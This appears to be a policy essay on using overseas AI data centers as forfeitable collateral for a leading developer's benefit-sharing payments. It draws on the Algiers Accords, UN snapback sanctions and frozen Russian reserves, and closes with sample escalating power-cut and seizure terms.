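Until Algeria certified that the Americans had left, either government could withdraw from the Accords on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and Algeria issued the certificate within those 72 hours, Iran still received its money. The nuclear agreement gave a joint commission 15 days to resolve a complaint, which the participants could extend by consensus. Further steps followed, and then 30 days at the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made a complaint in January 2020, and by the end of the month the commission's deadline had been extended indefinitely.

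A notice period gives an honest leader time to correct a mistake. A bank error takes days to fix, and each further week gives a dishonest leader more time to move its work elsewhere or prepare to retake the site. Ten days seems a reasonable compromise if no hardware may leave during that time. A leader that disputes the debt could suspend the deadline by depositing the full sum with a neutral bank until an arbitrator decides. It would lose only the use of the money in the meantime, and a leader that just wanted to stall would gain nothing.

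### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts the penalty without anyone having to decide, so the leader cannot talk the host out of it. But an error can set it off. Suppose a trigger has a 5 percent chance of misfiring each year, and the site is worth $30 billion and earns $10 billion a year. If the trigger forfeits the whole site, the leader can expect errors to cost it $1.5 billion a year. If the trigger only halves the power for three days, each error costs about $41 million, which averages about $2 million a year. Automatic triggers therefore suit penalties that the host can reverse.

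A discretionary trigger rarely misfires, but a host that the leader has bribed or threatened may never use it.

Snapback combined the two by making sanctions return unless the Security Council acted. After a notification, the council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the council's president had to. If the council didn't adopt the resolution, the sanctions returned after the thirtieth day. Iran's friends on the council could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under snapback a single critic with a veto could restore the old ones by blocking the resolution.

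France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process in August 2025. A draft that would have extended the relief failed on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Russia and China, both permanent members, could not prevent this.

Russia and China could still obstruct enforcement, however. Both deny that snapback took legal effect. In September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair and could not operate. That month the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate for the experts who monitor compliance, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports. Britain insisted that the sanctions remained binding on every member state. Snapback had restored the legal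 duty to apply the sanctions, but enforcing them still required the cooperation of states that opposed them.

A powerful party may also bargain the penalty away. In June 2026 the United States committed to ending all sanctions on Iran, including the UN ones, according to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). In September, however, it was still trying to have the UN sanctions monitored. Beneficiaries of a sharing promise could guard against such a deal by requiring their consent before anyone waives a default.

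The host could give its utility a standing order to reduce power to a data center when the bank's certificate arrives, unless the beneficiaries vote to stop the reduction. The host's government could still cancel the order, but it would have to do so openly.

### Graduated penalties

Small penalties are easier for a host to impose and to reverse, but the leader may accept them rather than keep its promise. Cutting power by a quarter at a site that earns $10 billion a year costs the leader about $48 million a week, if output falls in proportion. At that rate, the leader would take 21 weeks to lose as much as it saved by missing a $1 billion payment. Under a full shutdown, it would lose that much in about five weeks, or 26 if it could move 80 percent of the work elsewhere. The penalties therefore have to escalate within months and end in the loss of hardware.

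The Russian reserves suggest that holders are much more willing to freeze an asset than to take it. Most of the reserves are at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository, which held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). The European Union agreed in December 2025 to keep about €210 billion immobilized. It backed a loan for Ukraine with its own budget instead of seizing the money, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU’s Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026). Russia's central bank is challenging the decision, partly because the EU took it by majority vote. If the freeze needed unanimity, a single government could end it by refusing to renew it.

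Europe has been more willing to use the income from frozen Russian assets. By May 2026 Euroclear had sent Ukraine €6.6 billion earned on them, according to *Euroclear refuses to unfreeze Russian Central Bank’s assets*, from the Russian state agency TASS. Similarly, a host could rent out the leader's chips and pay the proceeds to the beneficiaries while the leader kept legal ownership. But unlike frozen cash, the chips would earn money only if the host could run them.

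A holder can face large claims even if it has seized nothing. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay 18.2 trillion rubles, about $250 billion. Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction, and an EU regulation blocks the claim, though Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). Lawyers told Reuters that Russia might pursue Euroclear's property in China, Kazakhstan or the UAE. In November Euroclear's head warned that handing over the Russian assets could bankrupt the company, since they make up more than 80 percent of its balance sheet, according to Moskva 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

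The comparison is limited because Russia never offered its reserves as collateral and can argue that the freeze violates its state immunity. A leader that had signed forfeiture terms would have a weaker case. The agreement should include a waiver of immunity, as the banking agreement that implemented the Algiers Accords did. It should also protect the utility and the building's owner, who would carry out the host's orders and might have property the leader could seize. The beneficiaries could promise to cover any losses the utility and owner suffer.

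### Replacing collateral lost by accident

If a fire or an enemy attack destroys the site, the leader should have to keep paying and replace what was lost. It could rebuild, pledge another site abroad or deposit cash. Rebuilding gives the leader compute it can use but can take years. Cash is available at once, and the leader would have to leave it on deposit only until the new chips were running. Insurers could pay the neutral bank directly, and the bank could release the money as replacement chips arrived.

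Another source of cash is the collateral's own income. Money in the Algiers security account earned interest, which went into a separate account that Iran could draw on when it had to refill the security account. A site that earns $10 billion a year could set aside 2 percent of that and have a $1 billion reserve in five years, which would pay for repairs after a fire but not for a new gigawatt of capacity.

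The replacement clause is most likely to fail if the leader blames the host for the loss and refuses to replace anything until an arbitrator rules. To prevent this, the agreement can require the leader to replace the collateral first and let the arbitrator divide the cost later. A host that caused the loss should pay for it, for example out of its share of the benefits.

### The top-up clause

Under the Algiers Accords, Iran had to keep money in a security account for Americans who won claims against it. In August 1981, the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch depositary. Of this, $1 billion went into the security account and the rest went to Iran. The two governments had chosen the Dutch central bank to manage the depositary, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981). Whenever the security account's balance fell below $500 million, Iran had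 to refill it promptly.

Iran replenished the account for years. On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. In a 1996 settlement worth $70 million to Iran, Iran agreed that the United States would pay part of the money into the account (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996), but the balance stayed below $500 million.

In Case A28, the American complaint about this, Iran argued that the account held more than enough, because only two private claims remained and they were worth no more than $62 million before interest. It also cited low oil prices and its war with Iraq, and promised to add money if an award required it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected these arguments. The text required $500 million, whether or not a smaller sum would do, and the parties could have written a guarantee that shrank over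 time if they had wanted one. Nor could anyone know how much would be enough without first deciding the remaining cases.

Iran had therefore been in breach for eight years, but the tribunal did not order it to pay. The tribunal said it expected Iran to comply and could not assume the breach would continue. The United States had also asked permission to pay anything it owed Iran into the account until the balance was back at $500 million. The tribunal refused this request for the same reason.

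The missing deposits may have done claimants little harm, since Iran maintained that every award had been paid in full from the account. But unlike cash, which keeps its face value, a cluster of chips loses value over eight years, so a top-up clause for data centers needs its own penalty, preferably one that requires no further ruling. One option, based on the American request, is for customers in the beneficiary countries to pay their fees for the leader's AI services into the neutral bank whenever the collateral falls short, until the gap closes.

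The minimum can be a dollar value if the leader promised a fixed payment, or a share of the leader's total compute if it promised to share income. An independent valuer can check the dollar value, but the leader may hide how much compute it has. Either minimum should fall as the leader pays. Iran's case shows how a minimum that stays fixed can come to look pointless to the party that has to maintain it.

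### Releasing the collateral

The Algiers account was to stay open until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. This protects claimants well, but a single unresolved claim can delay the release of the funds for years. In 2000, one of the open matters was an American counterclaim that, according to a dissenting Iranian arbitrator, had been dormant for 19 years. Some of Iran's own claims against the United States are still undecided, according to Mondaq.

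A fixed date avoids such delays but gives both sides a reason to act just before or just after it. Patell and Guest warned that a leader with bad intentions could wait for the date to pass. The beneficiary may instead hurry to act before it. The Europeans triggered snapback less than two months before they would have lost the option, as the UN resolution behind it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

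Releasing part of the collateral after each payment weakens both incentives, because less is at stake on any single day. It also gives the leader something back for every payment. But the leader could withdraw its newest chips and leave the oldest, so the valuer should price the remaining collateral before any chips are withdrawn.

### Sample terms for a 1-gigawatt cluster

Suppose the leader promises to pay $1 billion a year for ten years into a fund for several countries, including the host. American companies own the cluster, which is worth $30 billion. The chance of forfeiture after a default is one half, so the collateral should be worth at least twice what the leader still owes. The terms for a missed payment could be as follows.

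| Days after the bank certifies a missed payment | Step | How it can be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice begins, and no hardware may leave | The leader pays, or deposits the disputed sum |
| 10 | The utility cuts power to three quarters | The same, or two thirds of the beneficiaries vote to stop it |
| 40 | The utility cuts power completely | The same |
| 100 | The host may take chips worth twice the missed payment | The leader pays, the host declines, or an arbitrator finds that the money had arrived |

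The other terms would be:

1. Payment is due at noon on 1 March at a neutral central bank, which certifies the next day whether at least $990 million has arrived.
2. The host may take the whole site if the leader misses a second payment, or disables or removes chips.
3. The leader deposits $1 billion at signing, from which the bank pays the host for rent lost in an authorized shutdown.
4. The leader keeps paying after an accidental loss and has two years to replace the site. Insurance money stays with the bank until it does.
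5. A valuer prices the site every January. If it is worth less than twice the unpaid total, the leader has 90 days to add chips or cash, or to pay some of the debt early. After that, power falls to three quarters and local customers pay their fees to the bank until the gap closes.
6. The minimum falls by $2 billion with each payment. The leader may remove hardware if the rest is worth at least a quarter more than the minimum, and takes back everything once the tenth payment arrives.

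Suppose the leader makes two payments and misses the third. The bank certifies this on 2 March, power to the site falls on 12 March, and the site shuts down on 11 April. By 10 June the leader has lost about $1.8 billion of output, or $370 million if it moved 80 percent of the work elsewhere. The host may then take chips worth $2 billion, and the rest of the site stays off until the leader pays.

If the leader never pays again, it saves $8 billion. The site is worth about $20.6 billion by then, assuming its chips have lost value only because new ones are cheaper. At a 50% chance of forfeiture, the leader's expected loss is $10.3 billion, so the terms still deter it. The terms fail if the host tells the utility to ignore the certificate. But the beneficiaries would find out on 12 March, when the leader had withheld only one payment, and could stop whatever they were giving in return.

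In a false alarm, the leader sends the money on time, but an intermediary bank holds it for a compliance check until 14 March. The leader could have stopped the countdown with a second deposit but assumed the problem would clear. The site runs at three-quarters power for two days, which costs about $14 million. Under terms that allowed immediate seizure, the leader could have lost the whole site over the same delay.

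Suppose the leader's total compute doubles in the first year. At the end of that year, after the first payment, the site is worth about $24.7 billion and the minimum is $18 billion. The site's share of the leader's compute has halved, but the leader does not have to add anything because the payment is fixed.

If the leader had instead promised a share of its AI income, and that income had doubled along with its compute, the nine remaining payments would be $2 billion each. The minimum would rise to $36 billion, leaving a gap of $11.3 billion. Nobody can build data centers worth that much in 90 days, but the leader could close the gap by paying about $5.7 billion early, since each dollar it pays lowers the minimum by $2. It might prefer to default, which would save it $18 billion at an expected loss of about $12.3 billion. Reduced power and diverted fees probably wouldn't change its mind.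 The beneficiaries of an income-sharing promise should therefore ask for the larger stake at signing, while the leader still needs their agreement.
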